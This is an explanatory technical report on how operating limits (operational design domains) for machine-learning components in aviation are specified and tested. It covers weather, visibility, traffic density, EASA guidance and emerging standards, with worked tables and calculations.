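# Operating limits for machine learning in aviation: how weather, visibility and traffic density are specified and tested

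## Learned functions in aviation and why they need operating limits

Engineers use machine learning to build software from examples instead of writing out the rules that turn an input into an output. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Equipment makers and air traffic organisations now build such models into functions that affect safety, such as finding a runway in a camera image, spotting a glider that carries no transmitter, and forecasting where traffic will bunch up. The part of a system whose behaviour comes from training is its learned component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's regulator, uses the term AI/ML constituent, which also covers the processing just before and after the model.

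A learned component works reliably only in conditions like those its training and testing covered. Fog, low sun, a line of thunderstorms or unusually dense traffic can each fall outside those conditions. Users therefore need operating limits, a written statement of the conditions in which they may rely on the component. Aviation has set limits for conventional equipment for decades, but much of that experience does not apply to software that learned its behaviour from examples.

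### Five functions, from research to service

In a September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) described AI in aviation as moving from research and experimentation into practical use. Some functions are much closer to practical use than others.

| Function | Takes in | Puts out | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detection for landing | Images from a forward-facing camera | A box around the runway, from which later stages compute the aircraft's position | Research and test flights |
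| Camera detection of other aircraft | Video from cameras on the aircraft | The location of nearby traffic, as an alert to the pilot | Certification under way when last reported, in 2025 |
| Collision avoidance | Relative position and speed of nearby aircraft | A manoeuvre, such as a climb | Research |
| Conflict resolution for controllers | Tracks and plans of the aircraft in a sector | A suggested change of heading, level or speed | Trials in simulation |
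| Traffic forecasting | Schedules, live positions, weather, capacity | Future flight paths or traffic volumes | In service, as advice |

Runway detection is the first step of landing by camera. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with three stages. A learned detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the runway. A second stage crops the image to that box and finds the runway's corners and edges. A third can then use ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude from those points. The accompanying public dataset holds about 110,000 computer-generated images of approaches to major airports, at distances from 6,000 down to 280 metres. All of them show clear weather, because some of the image sources cannot render night or bad weather. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) is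 also limited to clear daylight. Companies have already flown such systems. In *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Bas Gouverneur, chief executive of the Swiss firm Daedalean, describes a 70-nautical-mile helicopter flight without satellite navigation that finished with optical landing guidance.

Daedalean also makes PilotEye, a camera system that looks for gliders, birds, parachutes and other traffic that may not broadcast their position. According to *Daedalean PilotEye*, a 2025 article from the American pilots' association AOPA, the system had passed two of four audits in a joint certification by EASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. At that time, no agency had certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. Gouverneur told Scerri that he was aiming for certification by the end of 2025.

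A detector reports where the other aircraft is and leaves the response to the pilot. A collision avoidance system also selects the manoeuvre. Airliners already carry one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, but engineers wrote its logic by hand. Researchers are studying learned versions, and some train neural networks to reproduce the very large decision tables of ACAS X, a newer family of systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, found great potential in learned collision avoidance but considerable uncertainty about how to certify it.

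On the ground, the controller has the corresponding task. A conflict is a predicted loss of the required separation between two aircraft. In the basic course for British en route controllers, the minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, January 2026) reports that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. Present tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts, and the controller decides how to resolve them. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes current tools in the same way and announces a successor for the Maastricht control centre that would go beyond detection. According to Carvell and colleagues, however, that prototype relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb written by people.

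Learned conflict resolution has reached simulator trials. Unmanned Airspace reported on a three-day trial by SESAR, the European air traffic research partnership, with eight controllers who each had more than ten years' experience. They separated traffic first with a conflict detector alone, then with added advice from a model trained on real controllers' decisions, and also with advice based on expert judgement. SESAR considered it too early to give results. According to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), Project Bluebird in Britain is aiming for a live shadow trial of one sector, in which software works on the real traffic picture while human controllers keep control. Of the two Bluebird agents that Carvell and colleagues tested, one follows written rules and the other runs a numerical optimisation, so neither is learned.

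Forecasting is the function already in service. The FAA's planning system SMART went live around Washington on 21 September 2026, and on 10 November the agency announced its extension to all 22 en route centres (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion. Its recommendations go through FAA specialists and the national command centre to local managers, who decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for separation. The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, saving an average of 10 minutes each.

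More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA in October to suspend the first rollout. They wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and of the standards SMART had to meet before it went nationwide. The FAA announced the expansion 50 days after the launch, but the announcement did not include those details. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of SMART is learned, because the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* attributes the predictions to "AI" without further detail.

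Two papers describe smaller forecasters. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (2026) presents AeroSense, which predicts traffic flow from the positions and motion of all aircraft at one moment. It runs on live data as a supplementary monitor of demand. In *FlowATC*, Petit, Torun and colleagues (2026) predict the paths of individual aircraft. They trained their model on 1.15 million recorded stretches of flight over the San Francisco Bay Area, and it generates a range of possible future paths for each new aircraft.

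### Training data, test data and detection scores

Developers divide their examples into three sets. The training set is the one to which the procedure fits the parameters. The validation set guides choices along the way, such as the size of the model or the moment to stop training. Developers hold the test set back until the end, and only the test score is a fair estimate of performance on new data, since a model can do very well on examples it has already fitted and badly on everything else. (Aviation engineers also use "validation" in an older sense, for checking that a system's requirements are the right ones.)

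Two images of the same runway taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the test score will overstate the detector's performance. Bougacha and colleagues therefore divided their data by airport, about half for training and half for testing, so that no runway appears in both.

After testing, the developer freezes the model. Gouverneur told AOPA that PilotEye's networks do not learn in flight and that the same input always produces the same output. Operating limits for this kind of product therefore concern fixed software in changing conditions.

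Evaluators score a detector with three measures. The first, intersection over union (IoU), is the area shared by the detector's box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a runway fills a rectangle 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 30 × 20 = 600 pixels and the combined area is 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Evaluators count a box as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. This box would pass at that threshold but fail at 0.75.

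Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of runways it finds. If a test set has 100 runways and the detector draws 90 boxes, of which 81 are correct and on different runways, its precision is 81/90 = 0.90 and its recall is 81/100 = 0.81. It has raised 9 false alarms and missed 19 runways. In traffic detection, misses are the more direct danger, but a pilot who gets too many false alarms will stop responding to real alarms.

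Most detectors attach a confidence score to each box. Requiring a higher minimum score usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as a number between 0 and 1, roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and papers report its mean over object classes as mAP. The result can depend considerably on the IoU threshold. One detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained scores 0.97 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.75 on the same test images. The stage that locates runway corners needs the tighter fit, because a box that cuts off a corner removes it from the cropped image.

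### Distribution shift

In this section, x is the input to a learned component and y is the correct answer. The probability distribution P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, such as a kind of image or traffic situation. P(y|x) is the distribution of correct answers for a given input. Their product is the distribution of the data, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x). Distribution shift occurs when P(x, y) in use differs from P(x, y) in training and testing. The difference can be in P(x), P(y|x) or both.

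Haze over an airport changes P(x), the distribution of input images. The runway looks paler and its edges have less contrast, so images of a kind that was rare in training become common. The correct answer stays the same because the runway's corners haven't moved. A test score can hide the problem because it is an average weighted by P(x). If a detector fails on 1% of clear images and 40% of hazy ones, and 2% of the test images are hazy, its overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 1.8%. In a week when half the approaches are hazy, the same detector's failure rate is 20.5%.

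A storm can change P(y|x). On most days, an aircraft at a certain point and heading turns left to join the usual arrival route. When a thunderstorm lies across that route, controllers send the aircraft right. If the forecaster's only input is the aircraft's recent track, that input is the same as on any other day, but the correct forecast is different.

Whether a storm changes the distribution of x or only P(y|x) depends on the component's inputs. Petit and colleagues trained their model on past trajectories alone, so weather can only appear in it as an unexplained change in what aircraft do. If a forecaster also receives weather data, the storm is part of x, and developers can cover it by collecting data from stormy days. More trajectories would not help the track-only model, which would just learn the mixture of left and right turns more accurately. In operation, an unusual x can in principle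 be detected when it arrives, before anyone acts on the output, whereas a change in P(y|x) alone becomes apparent only when the aircraft turns the opposite way from the forecast.

### The limits aviation already sets

Pilots and controllers routinely work within numerical limits. An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of speeds, altitudes and load factors within which the crew may fly it. Certification rules require the structure of a large aeroplane to withstand a manoeuvre of at least 2.5 times the force of gravity without lasting damage, and 1.5 times that load without breaking.

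Landings are subject to visibility minima, usually given as runway visual range, the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights. A standard (Category I) instrument approach generally requires at least 550 metres, and crews land in lower visibility only with better equipment, extra training and a suitably equipped airport. The manufacturer of a large aeroplane must also demonstrate safe take-offs and landings in a crosswind of at least 20 to 25 knots, depending on the aeroplane's stalling speed, and airlines base their own crosswind limits on the demonstrated figure.

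Airspace is also divided into sectors, each handled by one team of controllers and limited by a declared capacity. This is the number of aircraft the sector may receive, usually per hour, given the workload the team can handle. When expected demand exceeds capacity, flow managers delay flights on the ground or reroute them. The new flow-management software in the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) is meant to help balance demand and capacity, and SMART is an addition to that software.

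### Why these limits do not transfer

All of these limits rest on some understanding of why performance fails. Engineers choose the strength of a wing and then publish a limit well below it. A wing is also more likely to fail as the load increases, so one that holds at 2.5 times gravity will hold at 2, and engineers don't have to test every value in between.

The conditions in which a learned component fails are an unintended result of its training data and fitting procedure, and they can fall in the middle of its stated range. For example, a detector that works in 2 kilometres of visibility at noon may fail in 10 kilometres when the sun is low behind the runway. The underlying reason, as EASA notes, is that the behaviour of such a model is inseparable from its data and learning process, and may be difficult to describe through the usual breakdown of requirements. Engineers also cannot find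 these conditions by reading the program, because all they would see is a list of parameters.

Experiments by Bougacha and colleagues show that a detector can perform poorly within its declared limits and still detect runways outside them. They rendered the same set of aircraft positions, in clear weather, with five different image sources. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on the other four sources. Distance, angles and weather were all within the declared ranges, but the sources differed in texture and rendering, which no declared range covered. Simulators differ from one another in ways that real airports may not, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real flight. In another experiment, they trained a detector to report only runways for which the aircraft was inside the declared approach cone. It also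 detected 4,632 of the 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was just outside the cone.

A learned component therefore cannot simply use the limit of the task it takes over. Runway visual range measures what a pilot can see, and a detector may depend on different features of the image. Declared sector capacity reflects the workload of a human team, and a model's advice may get worse at a different traffic level. Vague statements do not help much either. AOPA reports that PilotEye tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens and that its performance degrades as visibility deteriorates, but a pilot would need to know at what visibility, against what background, and by how much.

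EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants early where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones. Applicants answer in writing by defining an operational domain for the whole system and an operational design domain for the learned component. EASA is still developing binding rules. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and, as of September 2026, had not responded to the comments on it, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

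## How an operational design domain is specified

The operational domain (OD) of a system is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For a camera-based landing aid, it might be daylight approaches to large airports in no more than moderate rain. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the learned component alone, in more detail. An airline needs the OD to know when its crews may use the landing aid, while the engineers who collect training images need the ODD for details such as how low the sun may be and how much the camera may shake.

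The two layers come from EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024). Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, and Level 2 covers systems that can act by themselves while a person oversees and can override them.

Car engineers used ODDs first, and they usually describe them through driving scenarios. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, argue that aviation cannot simply adopt the car standards because its regulations and safety assessments differ. They describe an ODD through data, as a list of parameters with the values each may take and, where relevant, how often those values occur.

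The parameters of an operational design domain can be sorted into three groups. Environmental parameters include wind, rain and dust and, for a camera, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters describe the aircraft, such as its altitude, speed and bank angle. System health parameters specify whether the component must tolerate wear or failures, such as a broken sensor. Health is easy to overlook when specifying weather limits, but a dirty lens in clear air can produce a worse picture than a clean one in haze.

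### From the OD to the ODD

According to EASA, aviation engineers have always recorded operating conditions, but less formally than a learned component requires. When they refine an operational domain (OD) into an operational design domain (ODD), they can change the ranges as well as add detail.

When a range changes, it usually becomes narrower. Suppose the landing aid's OD allows rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, but the runway detector performs well enough only up to 2.5. The detector's ODD then stops at 2.5. In heavier rain, either another part of the landing aid, such as satellite guidance, has to take over, or the designers have to lower the limit in the OD too.

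In exceptional cases, EASA allows a range to be wider in the ODD than in the OD to improve the model's performance. For example, if crews may use the landing aid down to 3 kilometres of visibility, the developer might also train the detector on images taken in visibility down to 2.5 kilometres, so that the crews' limit is not at the edge of the training data. Crews still may not use the system below 3 kilometres.

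Some parameters appear only in the ODD. EASA's examples include a camera's brightness and contrast characteristics, blur from vibration, and a microphone's sensitivity. Pilots don't check these before an approach, but they affect every input the model receives.

The permitted range for one parameter can also depend on the value of another. A plain list of minimum and maximum values allows every combination of values within those limits, including combinations that do not occur in real operations. For example, a bank angle of 20 degrees is normal while an aircraft lines up with the runway from 5 kilometres away, but alarming just before touchdown. An ODD that gives a single range for bank angle is therefore either too loose near the runway or too strict further out.

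### What the applicant has to document

Three of EASA's objectives govern this work. Under CO-04, the applicant writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system. It covers who the users are, which tasks they keep and which the system performs, and what happens when the system works normally and when it works badly. It also includes the OD and any known limitations and assumptions. For the landing aid, the applicant would have to explain what the pilot does if the runway box disappears from the display 500 metres before the threshold.

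Under DA-03, the applicant lists the ODD's parameters and links each one, where possible, to the OD parameter it refines. EASA expects industry standards to define the parameters.

DA-07 requires the applicant to validate the resulting ODD. Specialists in the aircraft system and in the learned component check whether the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete. They must also consider parameters defined by meaning rather than measurement, such as a type of weather or the structure of an airspace. Later objectives, including DM-08 (checking the data sets) and EXP-05 (monitoring inputs in operation), rely on the same ODD.

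Developers rarely get an ODD right at the first attempt. EASA expects them to revise it during training, and suggests that they could stop revising once the model meets certain performance requirements. A team whose detector fails in drizzle could exclude drizzle from the ODD and then meet those requirements. This is legitimate as long as the people responsible for the aircraft know, and under DA-08 the applicant must report such new requirements to the system level and its safety assessment. It is less sound if the team changes the limits after seeing the test scores, because it has then used the test set to choose the test conditions.

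### Data inside and outside the limits

Kaakai and colleagues divide the data a component may receive into categories. A simple ODD can illustrate these categories with two weather parameters, visibility from 3 to 30 kilometres and rain from 0 to 2.5 millimetres an hour.

| Category | Meaning | Weather example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD | Visibility of 12 km in rain of 1 mm/h |
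| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Visibility of 3 km in rain of 1 mm/h |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits together, within the ODD | Visibility of 3 km in rain of 2.5 mm/h |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits in a combination that does not occur | Visibility of 30 km through rain of 2.5 mm/h |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Fog with a visibility of 800 m |
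| Inlier | Falls inside the ODD only because of an error in handling the data | A report of 4,000 feet, about 1,200 m, stored as 4,000 m |
| Novelty | Within every declared range, but outside the ODD if it had all the parameters it needs | Visibility of 20 km after a shower, with low sun glaring off the wet runway |

Taken literally, the definition of an edge case includes every dry day, because rain is then at its minimum of zero. A sensible specification treats zero rain as an ordinary value and uses "edge case" only for limits the developer chose.

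The model must perform correctly on nominal data, edge cases and feasible corner cases. Developers should keep outliers, inliers and novelties out of the training data. In operation, a monitor can catch the foggy outlier by comparing the measured visibility with the limit. The same kind of check misses the wet runway in low sun, because both values are within range. Kaakai and colleagues note that it could detect a novelty only if the missing parameter were already in the ODD. An output outside its permitted range sometimes reveals a novelty, but the main defence is to identify the parameters thoroughly when specifying the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking independent inputs to catch inliers. A second visibility sensor that records 1,200 metres would expose the mistake with the units.

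The category also depends on whether the limits are those of the model or of the component around it, which includes the processing before and after the model. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned function for take-off, with an ODD from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach number is speed relative to the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. A take-off at sea level and Mach 0.1 is then an edge case for the model but nominal for the component. A take-off at the same speed from 500 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but still nominal for the component, which must keep the data from reaching the model and handle the situation another way.

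Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers did not mean to exclude them, the written operational design domain (ODD), with its limit of Mach 0.4, was wrong, and the ODD as operated extends to Mach 0.5. Such mistakes emerge in testing, in reviews of the ODD or in service.

### An ODD for a runway detector

EASA does not prescribe a format for these specifications. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), notes that developers have objectives to meet but no regulatory guidance on tools and methods. The 2025 preprint of the same work introduces a method for defining the concept of operations, the OD and the ODD. DLR uses a tabular language to define the two domains. A table is suitable because a reviewer can see each parameter's range, its dependencies and the OD entry it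 refines in a single row.

In the LARD 2.0 dataset for runway detectors, Bougacha and colleagues define an approach cone from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, the start of the landing surface. The aircraft's lateral angle from the centreline, measured at the threshold, must stay within 3 degrees. The aircraft may therefore be up to 6,000 × tan 3°, or about 314 metres, to either side of the centreline at the far end of the cone, but only about 15 metres at the near end, which is less than half the width of a typical 45-metre runway.

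The vertical angle must be between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees, measured from a point 305 metres beyond the threshold. This allows heights of roughly 200 to 570 metres at the far end and 18 to 53 metres at the near end. The permitted roll (bank) and yaw (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway's direction) decrease as the aircraft approaches.

The first five rows of the table below are from LARD 2.0, which also limits pitch to between 15 degrees nose-down and 5 degrees nose-up. The weather and blur rows and the whole last column are illustrative, and a developer would have to justify each value with tests.

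| Parameter | Permitted values | Stricter conditions | OD entry it refines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance before the threshold | 6,000 to 280 m | | Final approach |
| Lateral path angle | Within 3° | | Final approach |
| Vertical path angle | 1.8° to 5.2° | | Final approach |
| Roll | Within 30° | Within 15° from 4,500 m, within 10° from 2,500 m | Final approach |
| Yaw | Within 24° | Within 18.5° from 2,500 m | Final approach |
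| Visibility (meteorological optical range) | At least 2.5 km | At least 1.5 times the distance to the threshold | At least 3 km |
| Precipitation | None, or rain up to 2.5 mm/h | Rain only with a working wiper on the camera window | Light or moderate rain, no snow |
| Sun angle | At least 6° above the horizon | At least 35° if the sun is within 30° left or right of the camera's axis | Daylight |
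| Runway state | Dry, or wet with water up to 3 mm deep | | No snow, slush or ice |
| Image blur | Up to 3 pixels | Up to 1 pixel beyond 2,500 m | None |

The visibility limit has to depend on the distance to the runway, because a camera cannot be expected to find a runway 6 kilometres away when visibility is only 3 kilometres. If visibility must be at least 1.5 times the distance, the detector needs 9 kilometres of visibility at the start of the approach, 6 kilometres out. If visibility is 4.5 kilometres, the aircraft enters the ODD 3 kilometres from the threshold. Until then, the landing aid has to rely on something other than the detector, even though the weather is well within the OD.

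The effect of blur also depends on distance. LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and span 60 degrees, so a 45-metre-wide runway is about 7 pixels wide at 6,000 metres and 16 at 2,500 metres. A 3-pixel blur would cover almost half the runway's width at 6,000 metres.

The 35-degree sun limit is roughly the height at which the sun leaves the top of the picture, given the camera's 60-degree field of view and the permitted range of pitch. But at 50 degrees north, the midday sun in late December is less than 17 degrees above the horizon. Aircraft landing towards the south would be outside the ODD for about four hours around midday, even on a clear day. To avoid this restriction, a developer might prefer to collect images with the sun in view and relax the limit.

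The categories in the runway row come from the reports that airports issue to pilots, in which "wet" covers anything from visible dampness to water 3 millimetres deep. Those categories reflect how well tyres grip. A damp surface and a film of water can look quite different in a camera image, so reviewers under DA-07 could reasonably ask for finer categories.

An exact limit also needs a tolerance. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same aircraft position could fall inside the cone in one image source and just outside it in another, because the sources place runways slightly differently. The angles also cannot be set entirely independently, because changing roll or pitch alters the yaw. They therefore added tolerance margins and a separate band, the Extended ODD, for parameters that exceed their normal range but stay within twice the limit. Training on runways from this band improved detection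 there but lowered the score inside the strict ODD.

The table lacks one part of an ODD, the distribution of the conditions. Bougacha and colleagues drew aircraft positions uniformly from the permitted ranges, ten per runway in each of three distance segments, whereas real approaches cluster around the centreline and a slope of about 3 degrees. Uniform sampling is useful for testing the whole cone, but estimating how often the detector will fail in service also requires the ODD to state how common each condition is. For weather, the developer could take those frequencies from airport records.

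### Why "good weather" is not a limit

For weather, Bougacha and colleagues specify only "optimal weather conditions". This does little harm in a dataset with only clear-weather images, but it would be too vague for a product's ODD. Two people sorting recorded flights into permitted and excluded ones may disagree about a day with thin haze. A test engineer cannot produce edge cases without a defined limit, and the designer of a runtime monitor has no value to compare with the sensor reading.

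Official terms are better, but they were chosen for another purpose. Airports report CAVOK ("ceiling and visibility OK") when visibility is at least 10 kilometres, there is no cloud below 5,000 feet or the local minimum safe altitude, whichever is higher, and there are no storm clouds or significant weather. The definition is precise, and every part can be checked. However, it does not cover sun angle, and a runway can still be wet from an earlier shower.

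A limit such as "visibility of at least 5 kilometres" is incomplete unless it names the measure, because aviation measures visibility in more than one way. Meteorological optical range is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Runway visual range also depends on the brightness of the runway lights, so an airport can increase it at night by turning them up. The operational design domain for a daylight camera should specify meteorological optical range, because runway visual range can change when the air is no clearer.

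### An ODD for a conflict-resolution tool

Controllers describe sectors as "busy" or "quiet", but these terms are no more precise than "good weather". A tool that suggests how to keep aircraft apart needs limits on the number of aircraft and the traffic mix. The values in this example are again illustrative.

| Parameter | Permitted values | Stricter conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the sector at once | Up to 14 | Up to 9 if storms block part of the sector |
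| Aircraft climbing or descending | Up to 5 | Up to 3 if storms block part of the sector |
| Aircraft types | Jets and turboprops for which the tool has performance data | No formation flights or uncrewed aircraft |
| Speed difference between aircraft on the same route | Up to 150 knots | |

The first row counts aircraft present at the same moment, while declared sector capacity is usually a number per hour. Multiplying the hourly rate by the time each aircraft spends in the sector gives the average number present at once. At 40 aircraft an hour and 12 minutes each, the average is 40 × 12/60 = 8 aircraft. But arrivals bunch up, so a sector that stays within its hourly capacity can still exceed the tool's limit for several minutes.

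An aircraft count alone would not be enough to specify a traffic limit, because 14 airliners cruising along parallel routes may need no instructions, whereas five that climb and descend through one another's levels can keep a controller fully occupied. Traffic limits are in one respect easier to stay within than weather limits, since flow managers can delay flights to keep a sector below 14 aircraft.

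### Limits derived from data

The dependencies in these tables are expert guesses, and those for weather are hard to get right. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider some of them almost impossible to define in advance. Their method, also from DLR, derives the ODD from recorded operations instead.

Each recorded condition is a point whose coordinates are the parameter values, for example visibility, rain and distance. After removing duplicates, the method uses these points as anchors. Each anchor xᵢ gives any other condition x an affinity between 0 and 1, which is 1 at the anchor itself and declines with distance:

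αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The matrix Σᵢ sets how far the anchor's influence extends along each parameter. Anchors in densely recorded regions get a wider reach than isolated ones, so a single odd record cannot bring a large area into the ODD. The method then combines the affinities of all N anchors:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

When there is only one parameter, Σᵢ is the square of a width. A condition one width away from an anchor has an affinity of exp(−½), or about 0.61. If a second anchor is equally far away, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85.

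A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using recorded conditions that it held back earlier and the share of such conditions that the developer allows the ODD to wrongly exclude, say 10%. If the developer also has examples of forbidden conditions, the method reduces the reach of nearby anchors until each forbidden example has an affinity below a fixed maximum. The same data produce the same ODD regardless of their order, which makes the result easier to audit.

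Christensen and colleagues tested the method on simplified vertical and horizontal versions of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, for which the permitted ranges were already known. They used 622,110 anchors for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the ODD were inside the known ODD. With the 10% setting, however, it identified only 59% of the test conditions inside the known vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded data did not cover large parts of the permitted ranges, and the 10% applies only to conditions that resemble the recorded ones.

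They also compared the method with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. They removed a region from the vertical data and treated it as forbidden. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points from that region, because it covers any gap between recorded points. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% after they gave it examples of forbidden points.

The main weakness is that the derived ODD shows where data exist, which can differ from where the component is safe. It includes any unsafe conditions in the records and omits safe conditions that were never recorded. For weather, the gaps are likely to be near the limit a developer needs to set. Crews divert or wait when conditions approach their minima, so airline records contain few landings in that weather. Christensen and colleagues also have not tested what happens when conditions in service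 differ from the recorded ones, or when some records have the wrong label.

An expert can include a rare crosswind that nobody has recorded and exclude freezing rain before anyone flies through it. Data are better for finding correlations between parameters that the expert treated as independent. Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert work, which seems the right use for it. The expert's table sets the outer limits and the exclusions. If the ODD derived from data omits a combination of conditions that the table allows, either the combination cannot occur or the developer has not yet collected data for it.

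### Rules and standards as of December 2026

No binding aviation rule yet requires an ODD. Issue 02 is guidance, though EASA can apply it to an individual certification project. It also limits how critical a learned component may be. Aviation grades equipment and software by the worst effect a failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). EASA will initially accept models trained on labelled examples no higher than level C, and models that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level D. Ground systems for air traffic have a similar limit on their own scale.

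Designers can normally assign a lower assurance level to an item if an independent item backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for items inside a learned component. Guidance for automatic landings in fog, where an undetected error could destroy the aircraft, would therefore exceed the highest level EASA accepts for such components, however carefully the developer specified the ODD. A detector that only helps a pilot who can also see the runway is more likely to fall within the limit.

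In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for binding rules, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference for this work name Issue 02 as its basis, so the two-layer scheme is likely to influence the final rules. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the second notice, for individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, whose newest entry is dated 28 April 2026, does not list it, and in September Ryan still described the domain-specific requirements as something the agency was moving toward.

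EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue would add Level 3, in which the human may be remote or absent. It would also add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. Issue 02 did not cover reinforcement learning, so a conflict-resolution tool trained this way had no EASA guidance specific to its training method. EASA's document page still labels the new issue as proposed.

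The industry standard that DA-03 depends on is also unfinished. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, has been preparing a standard for systems built with machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Kaakai and colleagues developed their data categories as part of this effort and expected the standard to use them. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comment on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At an FAA meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases, which would help most with writing an ODD, are targeted for June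 2027.

In the United States, the main document is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024, a plan rather than a set of requirements. The FAA intends to work within its existing safety processes and introduce AI step by step, so that assurance methods can develop with experience. Airways reported that the roadmap also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. An ODD fits learned AI more easily, because evidence about a fixed model remains valid as long as the operating conditions hold. Weitering (2024) noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the FAA gave no dates for AI milestones, whereas EASA's roadmap runs to fully autonomous airliners around 2050.

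## How weather and visibility change what a camera-based function sees

A visibility limit in an operational design domain (ODD) is a proxy for loss of contrast, which affects a camera more directly. Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. Air reduces contrast more as distance increases. Sun, darkness, water, snow and cloud also change the image in ways that a visibility figure does not capture.

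### How air removes contrast

Fog droplets and dust scatter some of the runway's light away from the camera. They also scatter daylight into it, and this added light, called airlight, brightens dark and pale surfaces until they look alike. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, from the World Meteorological Organization, gives the law for an object against the horizon:

C(d) = C₀ × exp(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast at close range, d is the distance, and β, the extinction coefficient, measures how strongly the air weakens light. Light falls to 5% of its strength over one meteorological optical range (MOR), so β equals ln 20 divided by the MOR, or about 3/MOR.

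With an MOR of 3,000 metres, β is about 0.001 per metre. At a distance of 1,500 metres, exp(−1.5), or 22%, of the contrast remains. At 3,000 metres 5% remains, and at 6,000 metres only 0.25%. If the runway is 40 steps brighter than the grass beside it in clear air, on a camera's 256-step scale, the difference falls to about 9 steps from 1,500 metres away. From 6,000 metres it is a tenth of a step, which is lost in rounding and sensor noise.

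The share of contrast that remains depends only on the ratio of distance to MOR, so an ODD has to limit the two jointly. Under the landing aid's rule from the previous section, visibility must be at least 1.5 times the distance, so at least exp(−2), or about 14%, of the contrast remains throughout the approach. In general, keeping a share s of the contrast requires an MOR of at least 3/ln(1/s) times the distance. A detector that needs half of the original contrast would need an MOR of at least 4.3 times the distance, or 26 kilometres at the start of a 6-kilometre approach.

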